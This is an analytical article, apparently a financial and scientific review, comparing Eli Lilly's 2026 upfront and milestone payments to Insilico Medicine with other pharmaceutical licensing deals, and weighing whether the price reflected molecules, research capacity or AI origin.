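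Insilico also gave Lilly a set of drugs already in preclinical development, which InnoCare apparently did not. One would therefore expect Insilico to receive more at signing, and it did, by at least $15 million. A $15 million gap seems small if the licensed drugs were close to human trials, but the gap could be much larger if much of InnoCare's $100 million was due in the near term rather than at signing.

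InnoCare may have been more willing than Insilico to wait for payment, since a company with more income has less reason to ask for cash at signing. InnoCare had become profitable and had revenue of 1.14 billion yuan, roughly $160 million, in the first half of 2026, according to 财经网's *诺诚健华：与礼来达成研发和授权许可战略合作* (2026). That is almost three times Insilico's revenue for all of 2025.

In the InnoCare deal, Lilly agreed to pay up to $100 million in early payments, and billions in milestones, for a research program without an AI label. Deals with a large upfront payment and an even larger headline value are therefore not unique to AI companies.

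### Other early-stage deals without an AI label

Lilly's 2026 agreement with Haisco, another Chinese drugmaker, is closer in structure to the Insilico deal. It covers five early-stage programs in several disease areas, and World Pharma Today reports that Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to some of them. The companies have not disclosed the targets. Haisco could receive $87 million in upfront and near-term payments and $2.967 billion in milestones, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Haisco, Lilly Sign Licensing and Research Deal Worth Up to $3.054B*, but World Pharma Today describes the whole $87 million as upfront.

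In February 2026 Lilly agreed to pay a third Chinese company, Innovent, $350 million upfront and up to $8.5 billion in milestones for new cancer and immune drugs. Bloomberg's *Lilly Inks Deal with Innovent to Speed Up Early Drug Development* (2026) notes that the companies did not say how many medicines the deal covers. Innovent will also do more of the development than Insilico, taking programs from the first concept to the end of Phase II in China (Debbarma, *Innovent and Lilly to advance new oncology and immunology medicines*, 2026). Part of the $350 million may therefore be for clinical trials.

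Two smaller deals, both with Swedish companies, each involve a single drug. Lilly licensed an Alzheimer's compound, ACD680, from AlzeCure for $10 million upfront. Pinching (2026), in *Alzecure enters collaboration and with Lilly for Alzheimer's project*, reports that the total could exceed $1 billion before royalties. The compound is preclinical, according to Rallies' *Eli Lilly inks up to $1bn deal for AlzeCure's Alzheimer's candidate ACD680*. BioArctic will combine its technology for carrying drugs into the brain with a Lilly compound to make one new drug candidate. PharmaShots' *BioArctic and Lilly Sign Research and Collaboration Agreement* reports $30 million upfront and up to $770 million in milestones.

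| Lilly's partner | What the deal covers | Early payments | Headline value | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insilico | preclinical drugs and joint research | $115 million upfront | $2.75 billion | 4.2% |
| Innovent | research through Phase II | $350 million upfront | $8.85 billion | 4.0% |
| BioArctic | one new drug candidate | $30 million upfront | $0.8 billion | 3.8% |
| InnoCare | research on up to five targets | up to $100 million, upfront and near-term | $3.35 billion | at most 3.0% |
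| Haisco | five early-stage programs | up to $87 million, upfront and near-term | $3.05 billion | at most 2.8% |
| AlzeCure | one preclinical drug | $10 million upfront | about $1 billion | about 1% |

Insilico has the highest upfront share of the six and the second-largest upfront payment, so the table doesn't support the idea that Lilly offered it an unusually low share. The table omits some of Lilly's early-stage deals in 2026, including any whose terms are secret.

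A deal for one drug can also have a very low upfront share, as in AlzeCure's deal, where it was 1%. Alzheimer's drugs often fail but could sell extremely well, so a buyer can promise large milestone payments at little expected cost.

Other buyers sometimes pay a much larger share upfront for a preclinical drug. In 2025 Novartis agreed to pay Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals $200 million upfront and up to $2 billion later for a licence and collaboration centred on ARO-SNCA, a preclinical drug for Parkinson's disease. The upfront share was about 9%, more than twice Insilico's, and the payment was also larger in dollars. Gibson Dunn's *2026 Life Sciences Industry Outlook* presents the deal as an example of renewed interest in early-stage technology.

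The comparison could change if the payments are divided by the number of programs. InnoCare can receive at most $20 million in early payments for each of its five targets, and Haisco at most about $17 million for each of its five programs. If the Insilico agreement covers five programs, Lilly paid $23 million upfront for each, slightly more than either company's maximum. If it covers six, Lilly paid about $19 million for each. If it covers ten, Lilly paid $11.5 million for each, not much more than it paid AlzeCure for a single Alzheimer's compound.

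## How do other AI drug discovery deals split their money?

When large drugmakers have paid AI companies only for future research, the known upfront payments have mostly been $40 million to $55 million, about 3% to 4% of the headline value. Lilly's $115 million upfront payment to Insilico is at least twice as large. The closest match is a 2025 deal in which the French drugmaker Sanofi paid $125 million upfront for two existing drugs.

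### Thirteen deals compared

The table starts with the deals that included existing molecules. "Research" means the seller agreed to look for new drugs and the published terms mention no existing ones. A double dagger (‡) marks a figure that combines the upfront and near-term payments. The upfront share in those deals is lower than the percentage shown, unless the whole amount was due at signing.

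| Date | Buyer and seller | What the buyer gets | Upfront payment | Headline value | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Sanofi, Earendil Labs | two existing antibodies | $125 million | about $1.85 billion | 6.8% |
| January 2026 | Hygtia, Insilico | half the rights to one existing drug | $10 million | $66 million | 15% |
| **March 2026** | **Lilly, Insilico** | **existing drugs and research** | **$115 million** | **$2.75 billion** | **4.2%** |
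| January 2024 | Lilly, Isomorphic Labs | research | $45 million | about $1.75 billion | 2.6% |
| June 2025 | DoveTree, XtalPi | research | $51 million | $5.99 billion | 0.9% |
| August 2025 | Lilly, Superluminal | research | undisclosed | $1.3 billion, including a share purchase | unknown |
| January 2026 | Sanofi, Earendil Labs | research | up to $160 million‡ | $2.56 billion | at most 6.3% |
| January 2026 | Servier, Insilico | research | up to $32 million‡ | $888 million | at most 3.6% |
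| Early 2026 | Lilly, Nimbus | research | $55 million‡ | about $1.3 billion | at most 4.2% |
| June 2026 | SK Biopharmaceuticals, Insilico | research | up to $18 million‡ | more than $2.5 billion | at most 0.7% |
| July 2026 | Takeda, Insilico | research | about $60 million‡ | about $600 million | at most 10% |
| September 2026 | Genentech, Earendil Labs | research | $55 million | about $1.5 billion | 3.7% |
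| October 2026 | AstraZeneca, insitro | research | $40 million | about $1.5 billion | 2.7% |

Like the industry benchmarks, the table leaves out deals whose terms are secret. The "AI" label is also imprecise, because nearly every company that designs drugs now uses some machine learning.

### Do existing molecules bring more money at signing?

Seven of the 13 deals have a published upfront payment that isn't combined with anything else. In this small group, the three deals that include existing molecules had higher upfront shares (4.2% to 15%) than the four research deals (0.9% to 3.7%).

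AstraZeneca's deal with insitro, a Californian company, is for research and includes no existing molecule. The two companies will work on a severe liver disease and on diseases of the heart muscle, according to Wingrove (2026), in *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with insitro*. Insitro will look for the biological causes of these diseases, and AstraZeneca will choose which targets insitro develops into drug candidates. AstraZeneca will then run and pay for the trials. The $40 million therefore pays for work that insitro has yet to do, and for seeing the results before anyone else. Sharon Barr, who runs AstraZeneca's biopharmaceutical research, told Reuters that by the time a major journal publishes a new target, the company is "already a few steps too late".

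Genentech, the American arm of Roche, made a similar agreement three weeks earlier with Earendil Labs, an American company that uses AI to design antibodies. The deal has a headline value of $1.5 billion (Taylor, 2026, *Roche's Genentech inks $1.5B bispecific pact with fast-rising Earendil*). The upfront payment was reportedly $55 million, but this figure is less certain because it comes from a technology newsletter (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *Roche's Genentech Pays $55M Upfront for Earendil's AI-Designed Bispecifics*). According to the newsletter, the cancer programs are still in discovery, and Earendil will also do some of the early clinical work.

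The best evidence on existing molecules comes from Sanofi, which has signed both kinds of deal with Earendil. In April 2025 it licensed two bispecific antibodies, which are proteins built to bind two targets. Earendil Labs (2025) announced $125 million upfront and up to $1.72 billion in milestones. A $50 million payment was also due in the near term, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sanofi pens $1.8B research deal for 2 bispecific antibodies*. That payment seems to be part of the $1.72 billion, because adding it separately would bring the total to about $1.9 billion, not the $1.8 billion in the headline.

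Nine months later Sanofi hired Earendil to discover new antibodies for autoimmune and inflammatory diseases. Earendil Labs (2026) announced up to $160 million in upfront and near-term payments, the latter tied to early achievements in the programs. To compare the two deals fairly, the $50 million near-term payment has to be added to the earlier one:

| | Two existing antibodies | New research |
|---|---|---|
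| Upfront and near-term payments | $175 million | up to $160 million |
| Headline value | about $1.85 billion | $2.56 billion |
| Share paid early | 9.5% | at most 6.3% |

The existing antibodies brought larger early payments than the research deal, both in dollars and as a share of headline value, even though the research deal had the higher headline value. Early payments come to $87.5 million per antibody. The research deal covers "multiple" programs, and if there are four, early payments come to at most $40 million per program.

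The buyer and seller are the same in both deals, but by January 2026 Sanofi had worked with Earendil for most of a year and may have trusted its technology more, which would tend to raise the price of the research. The gap might have been wider if Sanofi had signed both contracts on the same day.

Some reports overstate the size of the research deal. BioSpace's *Backed by Sanofi, Pfizer, Earendil Bags $787M for AI-Driven Biologics Design* adds the $160 million to the $2.56 billion. But Cooley, which advised Earendil on the deal, says in *Earendil Labs Announces Strategic Collaboration With Sanofi* (2026) that the total includes the upfront payment. Some coverage of the Lilly deal contained the same error.

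Seven deals are too few to establish a rule for the industry. In J.P. Morgan's larger sample of licences by big drugmakers, the median upfront payment was higher for preclinical drugs than for discovery work in 2025, but lower in the first half of 2026. Those figures cover all kinds of technology, and a discovery deal often includes several programs.

### Why Hygtia's share is so high

Hygtia Therapeutics paid only $10 million upfront, but its deal has the highest upfront share in the table. Hygtia is a Chinese start-up founded in August 2025 with backing from the drugmaker Fosun Pharma. In January 2026 it took a half share in ISM8969, an Insilico drug that enters the brain and blocks a protein involved in inflammation. Insilico announced that the $10 million was due within 30 days of the agreement taking effect, out of a maximum of $66 million.

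The headline value is low partly because Insilico kept the other half of the rights. If the drug succeeds, much of Insilico's reward will come from that half, which the headline value doesn't include. Lilly, by contrast, took all the rights to the drugs it licensed, so Insilico can profit from their success only through milestones and royalties. Suppose a seller could sell a drug outright for $20 million upfront and $380 million in milestones, or sell half of it for $10 million upfront and $56 million in milestones. The upfront share would be 5% in the outright sale and 15% in the half sale, even though the buyer would pay the same amount upfront per percentage point of the rights.

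ISM8969 was close to human trials when Hygtia bought in. Insilico dosed the first volunteer in an Australian Phase I trial in June 2026, five months after the announcement. Insilico called this the first clinical milestone of the collaboration but did not say whether it triggered a payment. The trial also includes obese adults at risk of heart disease, so the drug may have uses beyond its original focus, Parkinson's disease.

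### Insilico's other research deals in 2026

Two of Insilico's research deals show that a headline value can be a poor guide to how the money is split. On 22 June, Insilico announced an agreement with the South Korean company SK Biopharmaceuticals to look for drugs against inflammatory and degenerative diseases of the nervous system. Insilico can receive up to $18 million in upfront and near-term milestone payments, and more than $2.5 billion in total. The agreement with Takeda, announced on 2 July, has a headline value of only about $600 million, but Insilico expects about $60 million of that in project initiation fees, near-term payments and milestones.

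The SK deal is four times larger by headline value, while the Takeda deal brings more than three times as much early money. A rough valuation puts them close together. In the middle case of the valuation above, milestones for preclinical drugs were worth 2.0 cents on the dollar:

| | SK Biopharmaceuticals | Takeda |
|---|---|---|
| Early payments, if all fall due | $18 million | $60 million |
| Other milestones, at most | about $2,480 million | about $540 million |
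| Value of those milestones at 2.0 cents | $50 million | $11 million |
| Total | $68 million | $71 million |

The calculation probably overvalues the SK deal relative to the Takeda deal. Neither deal starts with a molecule, so 2.0 cents is too high for both, and SK's total depends much more on that rate. At 1.0 cent, the SK deal would be worth $43 million and the Takeda deal $65 million. However, some of Takeda's $60 million depends on milestones and may never be paid.

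Fierce Biotech's *Insilico lands heavily backloaded $2.5B AI drug discovery deal with SK Biopharm* describes the deal's payment structure accurately. But BioSpace's *Insilico's AI Design Engine Bags Deal With Korean Biotech Worth Possible $2.5B* calls the $18 million an "upfront payment".

Figures that combine upfront and near-term payments can considerably overstate the upfront payment. In January, Servier agreed to pay Insilico up to $32 million in upfront and near-term research payments to search for cancer drugs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Voluntary Announcement on Multi-Year Collaboration with Servier for Drug Discovery and Development* (2026), Servier will also share the research costs, and Insilico must find candidates that meet criteria set in advance.

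Insilico's half-year accounts suggest that Servier had paid well under $32 million by the end of June. Insilico earned $10.4 million from customers outside the United States in those six months. If Lilly had paid in full by then, Insilico also held at most $10.1 million in advance payments from everyone else. So it could have received at most about $20 million under its new deals with Servier, Hygtia and all its other non-American partners. Hygtia's $10 million was probably part of that, which would leave no more than about $10 million for Servier, or 1.2% of that deal's headline value. The limit for Servier would be closer to $20 million if Insilico recorded Hygtia's payment as something other than revenue.

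Insilico could receive up to $120 million in early payments from Servier, SK, Takeda and Hygtia combined, and Lilly alone owed it nearly as much at signing. The four smaller deals have a combined headline value of about $4.05 billion, so early payments make up at most 3.0% of their value, compared with 4.2% for the Lilly deal.

Insilico also signed research deals with several Chinese companies in 2026. The largest deal with a published value is with Qilu Pharmaceutical, for drugs against heart and metabolic diseases, and could bring Insilico up to $120 million. Insilico announced an alliance with the Taiwanese manufacturer Bora Pharmaceuticals before the two companies had negotiated the binding agreements.

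### What Lilly paid other AI companies

Lilly's known early payments to other AI companies are at most about half of what it paid Insilico. Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, announced in January 2024 that Lilly would pay it $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestones. The agreement was for research on small-molecule drugs against several targets.

Early in 2026 Lilly agreed to pay the American company Nimbus Therapeutics $55 million in upfront and near-term payments to develop new obesity pills. *Lilly and Nimbus Forge US$1.3 B Collaboration to Develop Oral Obesity Treatment* (Udar, 2026) describes Nimbus's methods as AI-enabled computational drug discovery. The $55 million is about 4% of the $1.3 billion total, almost the same as Insilico's upfront share, but part of it may depend on early milestones.

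The deal with Superluminal Medicines, a Boston start-up, also concerns obesity and related diseases. Its $1.3 billion headline value includes upfront payments, milestones and an investment by Lilly in Superluminal's shares. BioSpace's *Eli Lilly Keeps Obesity Pipeline Fresh With $1.3B Superluminal Partnership* reports that the companies gave no breakdown. Lilly had already invested in Superluminal in 2024. The share investment makes the headline value harder to compare, because Lilly receives shares it could later sell.

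Superluminal had five drug projects of its own when it signed with Lilly, including one in the final studies before human trials, but Lilly hired it to find new molecules. Lilly has also worked with insitro on AI models that predict how small molecules behave in living organisms, according to Wingrove. That arrangement gives Lilly a tool for its own chemists, as did the software licence it bought from Insilico in 2023.

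Of Lilly's four AI deals in the table, the Insilico agreement is the only one known to include existing drugs, and it has the largest known upfront payment. That fits the pattern in the Sanofi deals. But the Insilico agreement also has the highest headline value, so it may just cover more programs.

### Is $115 million unusual?

In dollars, Lilly's $115 million upfront payment to Insilico stands out more than the deal's headline value. The headline value is the second highest in the table, but two others are within about 10% of it, and the DoveTree deal's is more than twice as large. The upfront payment is the second largest known, after Sanofi's payment for its two antibodies, and the next largest is $55 million. The upfront payment in Sanofi's research deal could also be larger than Lilly's, if more than $115 million of the $160 million was due at signing.

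The upfront share of 4.2% is higher than in any research deal with an unmixed figure, though not by much. Genentech's share was 3.7%.

Lilly's upfront payment looks less generous per drug. Sanofi paid $62.5 million upfront per antibody. Lilly licensed at least two drugs from Insilico, so it paid at most $57.5 million upfront per drug, even if none of that money was for the joint research.

Sanofi had reasons to pay more per drug. Both antibodies act on TL1A, a target for inflammatory bowel disease that had attracted several large drugmakers. Antibodies also usually face competition from copies later than pills do, and Insilico's licensed drugs are pills. If those pills include a GLP-1 drug, it alone could account for a large part of the $115 million.

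In the four research deals with unmixed figures, AI companies received $40 million to $55 million upfront without having a molecule to sell. The median was $48 million, which falls between J.P. Morgan's 2025 and 2026 medians for all discovery deals by large drugmakers, so these companies received roughly the usual price for early research.

### What has XtalPi received from DoveTree?

The DoveTree deal has by far the highest headline value in the table, and its history shows how easily such figures change. XtalPi is a Chinese company that combines AI with robotic laboratories. DoveTree is a young American company founded by Gregory Verdine, a Harvard chemist and biotechnology entrepreneur. The two companies signed a letter of intent in June 2025. DoveTree would pay XtalPi $51 million within ten days of signing the final contract and $49 million within 180 days. BioSpectrum Asia reported that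 milestone payments could exceed $10 billion.

The final contract cut the milestones to $5.89 billion but kept both early payments, so XtalPi's guaranteed money stayed the same, according to XtalPi's *Updates in Relation to the Collaboration with DoveTree* (2025). The publicly disclosed headline value fell by more than $4 billion in about six weeks.

Investors did not seem to mind the lost milestones. XtalPi's shares closed 12.4% higher the day after the announcement, according to Yicai Global's *XtalPi Soars After Chinese AI Drug Developer Reveals USD6 Billion DoveTree Deal*. By then XtalPi had a binding contract and had received $51 million, which may have mattered more to investors.

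XtalPi describes the $5.89 billion as regulatory and commercial milestones. In the earlier five-program example, payments for approval and sales were worth only about half a cent on the dollar. If nearly all of DoveTree's milestones are of that kind, the full $5.89 billion was worth about $32 million, and the $4 billion that disappeared was worth about $22 million. Both figures are probably too high, because DoveTree's programs had no molecules at signing.

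A year later, XtalPi seems to have received less than it was due under the contract. XtalPi's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports a second payment of $19 million from a "major pipeline licensing project". The report does not name the customer, but it gives the project's earlier upfront payment as $51 million, which matches the DoveTree deal. Under the original timetable, the remaining $49 million of the first $100 million was due around the end of 2025. So DoveTree had apparently paid $70 million of that $100 million. The $70 million is 1.2% of the deal's headline value.

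XtalPi did not explain the missing $30 million and said the collaboration had "progressed well". The companies may have agreed that DoveTree would pay the $49 million in instalments. If not, even a second payment with a fixed date was less secure than money paid at signing. This risk is much smaller with a buyer like Lilly than with a start-up like DoveTree.

The collaboration has produced one cancer drug that is now in the studies needed for permission to start human trials. XtalPi expects to apply for that permission in 2027, about two years after signing. The companies are also still working on targets that are hard to reach with ordinary drugs.

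The upfront payment also distorted XtalPi's results. The company counted the whole $51 million as revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later, its half-year revenue was 24% lower, even though revenue from everything else had risen by 74%. XtalPi went from a profit of 76 million yuan to a loss of 225 million yuan, partly because it had also increased research spending by two-thirds. Insilico could see a similar drop in 2027, since it recognised most of Lilly's payment in the first half of 2026.

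### Other older deals

XtalPi's much less publicized work with PharmaEngine, a Taiwanese cancer drug company, has progressed further. In September 2025 regulators in Australia and Taiwan cleared their drug PEP08 for Phase I trials, and BioWorld reported that this triggered a payment to XtalPi. The amount is not public. XtalPi has since reported that the trial is enrolling patients with solid tumours and that the two companies have started a second program.

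Earendil has collected its $125 million from Sanofi for the two antibodies. It is unclear whether it has also received the $50 million near-term payment. Sanofi has since signed the research deal and invested in Earendil as part of a $787 million fundraising that also included Pfizer. That suggests Sanofi was happy with what it had seen, though a buyer can like a company's technology before any of its drugs has worked in patients.

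Isomorphic's research for Lilly has been slower to reach clinical trials. Almost three years after that deal, Isomorphic had not yet started its first trials. It aimed to start them by the end of 2026, a year later than originally planned, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). Lilly may have paid milestones for earlier laboratory work, but it has probably not yet owed Isomorphic anything for a drug entering trials. Despite the delay, Isomorphic announced a cancer research collaboration with the American drugmaker MSD on 19 November 2026. That deal also includes an upfront payment and milestones.

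## Was Lilly paying for the molecules, the research or the AI?

Lilly was probably paying mainly for the existing molecules, and perhaps mostly for one weekly pill for diabetes and obesity. Other drugmakers have paid much less upfront for research from the same AI platform, and companies that do not sell AI have received similar or larger sums for early-stage drugs. There is little sign that Lilly paid extra for the AI itself, though the price alone cannot rule that out.

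### Four explanations of the price

The $115 million upfront payment covered several things, and Lilly has not said how much it paid for each. Any one of four things could account for most of the price, and each would imply a different pattern in other deals.

| What Lilly valued | What other deals should show |
|---|---|
| The quality and readiness of the molecules | Insilico gets more upfront for existing drugs than for research, and more for drugs closer to human trials |
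| The size of the disease market | Any seller gets a high price for a promising obesity or diabetes drug, with or without AI |
| Insilico's platform and its fast, cheap laboratory work | Buyers pay similar amounts for research alone |
| AI origin as such | AI-designed drugs cost more than equally good drugs from other sources |

AI can also raise the price indirectly. If Insilico's software produces better molecules, Lilly will pay more for them, but the extra money is for quality, since Lilly would pay just as much for an equally good molecule from ordinary chemistry. A premium for AI origin is any amount Lilly paid beyond what it would have paid for the same molecule and data from another source.

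### Did the licence include a GLP-1 drug?

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that raises insulin after meals and reduces appetite, so they treat both diabetes and obesity. The unnamed sources who told the Financial Times that Lilly would get exclusive rights to sell one for diabetes seem to have known the contract's terms. According to Reuters' *Eli Lilly to sign $2 billion deal for AI drug development* (2026), the newspaper also reported the $115 million upfront payment and said the announcement would come later that day. Both details were correct, though the newspaper's total of "more than $2 billion" was less exact.

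Insilico's pipeline charts also suggest this. The charts in its March annual results and August interim report both include a once-weekly oral GLP-1 drug for metabolic diseases. In March, just before the deal, Insilico still held the worldwide rights. By August, it listed an "undisclosed partner" for the drug and no longer claimed rights in any territory. The chart also leaves the territory blank for the drugs that Exelixis and Stemline licensed outright.

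The timing is consistent with Lilly being the buyer of the GLP-1 drug. Of the deals that Insilico reported for 2026, only Lilly's was a worldwide licence for existing drugs. But Insilico sometimes licenses drugs without naming the buyer, as it did in 2025 with the Greater China rights to a pain drug, so the GLP-1 drug could have gone to another company. Neither Lilly nor Insilico has confirmed that Lilly's licence includes it.

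The licence covers more than one program, and the charts do not identify the others. In November 2025, Insilico Medicine announced eight drug programs for metabolic and heart diseases, including a daily and a weekly GLP-1 pill. The daily pill was in the final studies before human trials, and the weekly one was slightly behind. The daily pill is not on either chart. Lilly may have licensed it too, or Insilico may have stopped developing it or left it off the charts, which cover only selected programs.

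Lilly took only part of the portfolio. In August, Insilico still had worldwide rights to four of the eight programs, including one that blocks the receptor for GIP, another gut hormone. All eight came from the same software, so their AI origin cannot explain why Lilly took some and not others.

### What would a weekly pill add to Lilly's products?

Patients inject tirzepatide, the drug in Mounjaro and Zepbound, once a week. They take Foundayo, Lilly's GLP-1 pill for obesity, every day. A weekly pill would need neither a needle nor a daily routine, which could attract people who do not want the existing treatments or do not keep up with them. It could also give Lilly a newer product to sell when its older patents expire.

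Insilico designed both of its GLP-1 pills to work at low doses, so that a patient could take them with other drugs. It also predicted that the weekly pill would cause at least as much weight loss as existing daily pills, though no one had yet tested the drug in people.

A deal between two other companies gives an idea of what such a drug can cost. In September 2026 the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk agreed to pay Hengrui $300 million upfront for HRS-1596, a weekly obesity pill, according to *Novo to pay Hengrui up to $2.6B for a once-weekly obesity pill* (Gardner, 2026). Novo's rights exclude China and some neighbouring markets. The upfront payment is 10% to 12% of the deal's maximum value, depending on whether the reported $2.6 billion includes it. The Biotech Times' *Novo Nordisk licenses Hengrui's oral GLP-1/GIP agonist for $2.6bn* (2026) describes the drug as close to Phase I.

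Hengrui is a conventional drugmaker, yet it received more than two and a half times as much for one pill as Insilico received for a portfolio of drugs and a research program. If Lilly did get a weekly GLP-1 pill, the size of the market for it could easily explain the whole $115 million.

Hengrui's pill, however, acts on the receptors for both GLP-1 and GIP, as tirzepatide does, while Insilico's acts only on the GLP-1 receptor. Hengrui's may also have been closer to trials when Novo bought it.

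Novo also had more reason to pay. Gardner notes that Zepbound has been taking market share from Novo, whose obesity drug, Wegovy, could face generic competition in the early 2030s. Lilly already leads the market, so a new pill would partly replace its own sales. If a weekly pill sold $3 billion a year, but $2 billion of that came from patients who would otherwise have used another Lilly drug, it would add only $1 billion to Lilly's sales. But Lilly would lose some of those patients if a competitor bought the pill, so it has a reason to pay more than the added sales alone would justify.

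### What does the platform cost without finished molecules?

Three companies that bought only research from Insilico agreed to smaller early payments than Lilly's $115 million upfront, which suggests that Lilly did not mainly want Insilico's platform. The early payments were about $60 million from Takeda, up to $32 million from Servier and up to $18 million from SK Biopharmaceuticals, including payments due after signing. If the joint research in Lilly's deal was worth between $18 million and $60 million at signing, the other $55 million to $97 million, or 48% to 84% of the upfront payment, was for the licensed drugs.

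The estimate could be too high if Lilly's research covers many more programs than the other three deals do. Lilly's experience would be a reason for Insilico to accept less upfront, because Lilly gets more trials and approvals than most companies.

Lilly's own earlier purchases are a closer comparison. The headline value rose more than twentyfold between the November 2025 research deal and the March 2026 deal, but the platform cannot have become that much more valuable in four months. The main known change is that Lilly also got existing drugs, although it may have ordered more research too.

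Also in November 2025, Lilly signed a deal with XtalPi that pharmaphorum puts at $345 million, again far below the total for the March deal.

Lilly already had a licence to use the software, so it did not need a $115 million deal for that. The joint research adds Insilico's scientists and laboratories.

Those laboratories, mostly in China, may be worth more to Lilly than the software because they can make and test molecules quickly. On the August earnings call, Insilico Medicine said that the leading AI labs would not catch up soon in drug discovery without people and laboratory partners in China. If that is right, buyers who pay for "AI" are partly paying for access to fast Chinese chemistry, which they can also get from companies without an AI platform. Lilly has been doing so on a large scale and plans to invest $3 billion in China over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Eli Lilly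 leans into AI drug discovery with new licensing deal* (2026).

### Is there a premium for AI origin?

Exelixis paid Insilico at least four times as much upfront for one drug as Stemline paid for either of the two it licensed. All three drugs came from Insilico's AI platform, so AI origin cannot explain the gap. Readiness for trials explains some of it, since only the Exelixis drug is known to have had permission for trials when the buyer licensed it.

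Insilico's earlier deals for seven of its own drugs brought in an average of at most $18.6 million upfront per drug. At that price, $115 million would buy about six drugs. But the average is low partly because some buyers took only half the rights or a single region, so Lilly may have paid ordinary prices for fewer than six drugs, especially if one was a GLP-1 pill.

Lilly has not paid companies without an AI label much less. InnoCare could receive early payments close to Insilico's, even though it is not providing any existing drugs. AI companies also have not received more than the usual upfront price for early research.

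Lilly may believe in AI even though it paid no visible premium for it. Several AI companies can now design a molecule against a chosen target, and competition between them keeps the price down. A buyer with strong AI of its own also has less reason to pay for someone else's. Zhavoronkov told CNBC that Lilly is ahead of Insilico in some areas of AI, The Decoder reports. Lilly offers a discovery platform to smaller biotechnology companies, according to BioPharma Dive.

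### What the two companies say

Lilly has publicly explained the deal in terms of research. In Insilico's March press release, Andrew Adams, who runs molecule discovery at Lilly, called Insilico's AI-enabled discovery "a powerful complement" to Lilly's expertise in clinical development. He said the collaboration would let Lilly "explore novel mechanisms" and find promising drug candidates faster.

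Adams did not mention the licensed drugs, although they probably account for much of the price. His reference to novel mechanisms cannot describe a GLP-1 drug, since GLP-1 is one of the best-known targets in medicine. It fits the joint research better. Companies write such statements to promote a partnership, and Lilly had a commercial reason not to draw attention to a possible new obesity pill. Adams also has a tie to Insilico, whose new "Longevity Board" he was chairing by June, according to Fortune (2026).

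Insilico's explanation has varied with the audience. In the press release, Zhavoronkov called the deal "a testament to the power of AI". Five months later, on the August call, he told investors that "the real value is in the drugs", because AI models now change every few weeks while a good drug keeps its value. He also doubted that companies could survive by selling AI models to drugmakers, whose budgets for early discovery software are small.

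The two statements are compatible, because Insilico uses AI to make the drugs it sells. But the second implies that a buyer should pay for the drug rather than the model behind it. On the same call, Zhavoronkov said that general AI models from the leading labs were becoming comparable to Insilico's at finding targets, but that he thought Insilico was still well ahead in chemistry. Insilico's platform is worth less to a partner planning years of research if its advantage may not last.

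Zhavoronkov has an interest in this argument because software made up only 2.5% of Insilico's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of its competitors depend more on selling access to their models. He is more informative about how Insilico chooses projects. He said that some of its molecules are "designed for licensing", with properties that large drugmakers have said they want, and that drugmakers dislike unproven targets until a drug has worked in a Phase II trial. A weekly GLP-1 pill fits that strategy well because it combines a new molecule with a proven target.

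### How strong is Insilico's discovery record?

A good record could justify a higher price for Insilico's work, even without a premium for AI origin. The company's count of preclinical candidates rose from 22 in November 2025 to 28 in March 2026 and 33 in August. In late September it announced another, a second drug that blocks the GIP receptor (Insilico Medicine, *Breaking the Safety Barrier*, 2026).

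Few companies of Insilico's size produce so many drug candidates, and the number matters to Lilly because a research program that never yields a candidate has no value to it. But Insilico itself decides when a molecule becomes a candidate, so the total measures activity better than quality. The 13 permissions for human trials and the licences to outside buyers are stronger evidence of quality, because regulators and buyers examined the data.

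Most of the candidates also use known biology. Insilico says that six of the 33 act on targets that no one else is pursuing for the same disease, while the other 27 are meant to improve on existing approaches. This is a good record for the work Lilly ordered, in which Lilly picks the targets and Insilico designs the molecules, but it is weaker evidence that Insilico can find new ways to treat a disease.

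The speed claims depend heavily on the comparison. Insilico has set its average of 12 to 18 months per candidate against two different figures for traditional methods:

| Traditional time, according to Insilico | Source of the figure | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 years | 2026 financial reports | 3 to 3.5 years |
| 2.5 to 4 years | November 2025 announcement | 1 to 3 years |

Neither document compares similar projects. A fair test would match Insilico's programs with others that had equally familiar targets and equally fast laboratories.

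Development time also varies between programs. Insilico needed 14 months and fewer than 200 molecules for its first GIP drug, and eight months for a candidate in its collaboration with the Chinese company Hisun. Its new pain drug, which it nominated as a candidate in July 2026, took longer. Zhavoronkov said on the August call that a promising early experiment on the target had taken place almost two years before. The work included eight months of checking that the target was worth pursuing. Insilico can skip much of that checking when Lilly supplies a target it already trusts.

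Faster drug design is a reason for Lilly to pay more for the joint research, but it adds little to the value of drugs Insilico had already designed. Lilly would pay for a finished molecule according to its quality, whether it took one year to design or five.

### What does the rentosertib trial add?

Insilico's best evidence from patients comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used its software both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

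The Phase IIa results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug (72% to 83% of patients) as with the placebo (71%). Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

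The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. An increase is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity.

The difference of about 119 mL is uncertain because the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval was 11 to 186 mL for the 60 mg group and −116 to 76 mL for the placebo group. Together, these give a rough interval for the difference of slightly below zero to about 245 mL, so chance could explain it. The result also comes from the best of the three dosing schedules, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

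On the August call, Feng Ren compared rentosertib favourably with competing drugs that only slow the loss of lung capacity. But the comparison is unreliable because the results come from different trials with different patients. The Phase III trial now under way in China should provide much better evidence. Insilico has paused its American application for the oral drug, citing a change in research strategy.

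Even a clear success in the rentosertib trial would be weak evidence about the value of what Lilly bought. Rentosertib was apparently not part of the deal, since Insilico still lists worldwide rights to it. The most impressive part of its history is the choice of a new target, but Lilly picks the targets in the joint research, and GLP-1 was a proven target long before Insilico worked on it. The trial is more relevant as evidence that Insilico can design a molecule that people tolerate and that may work.

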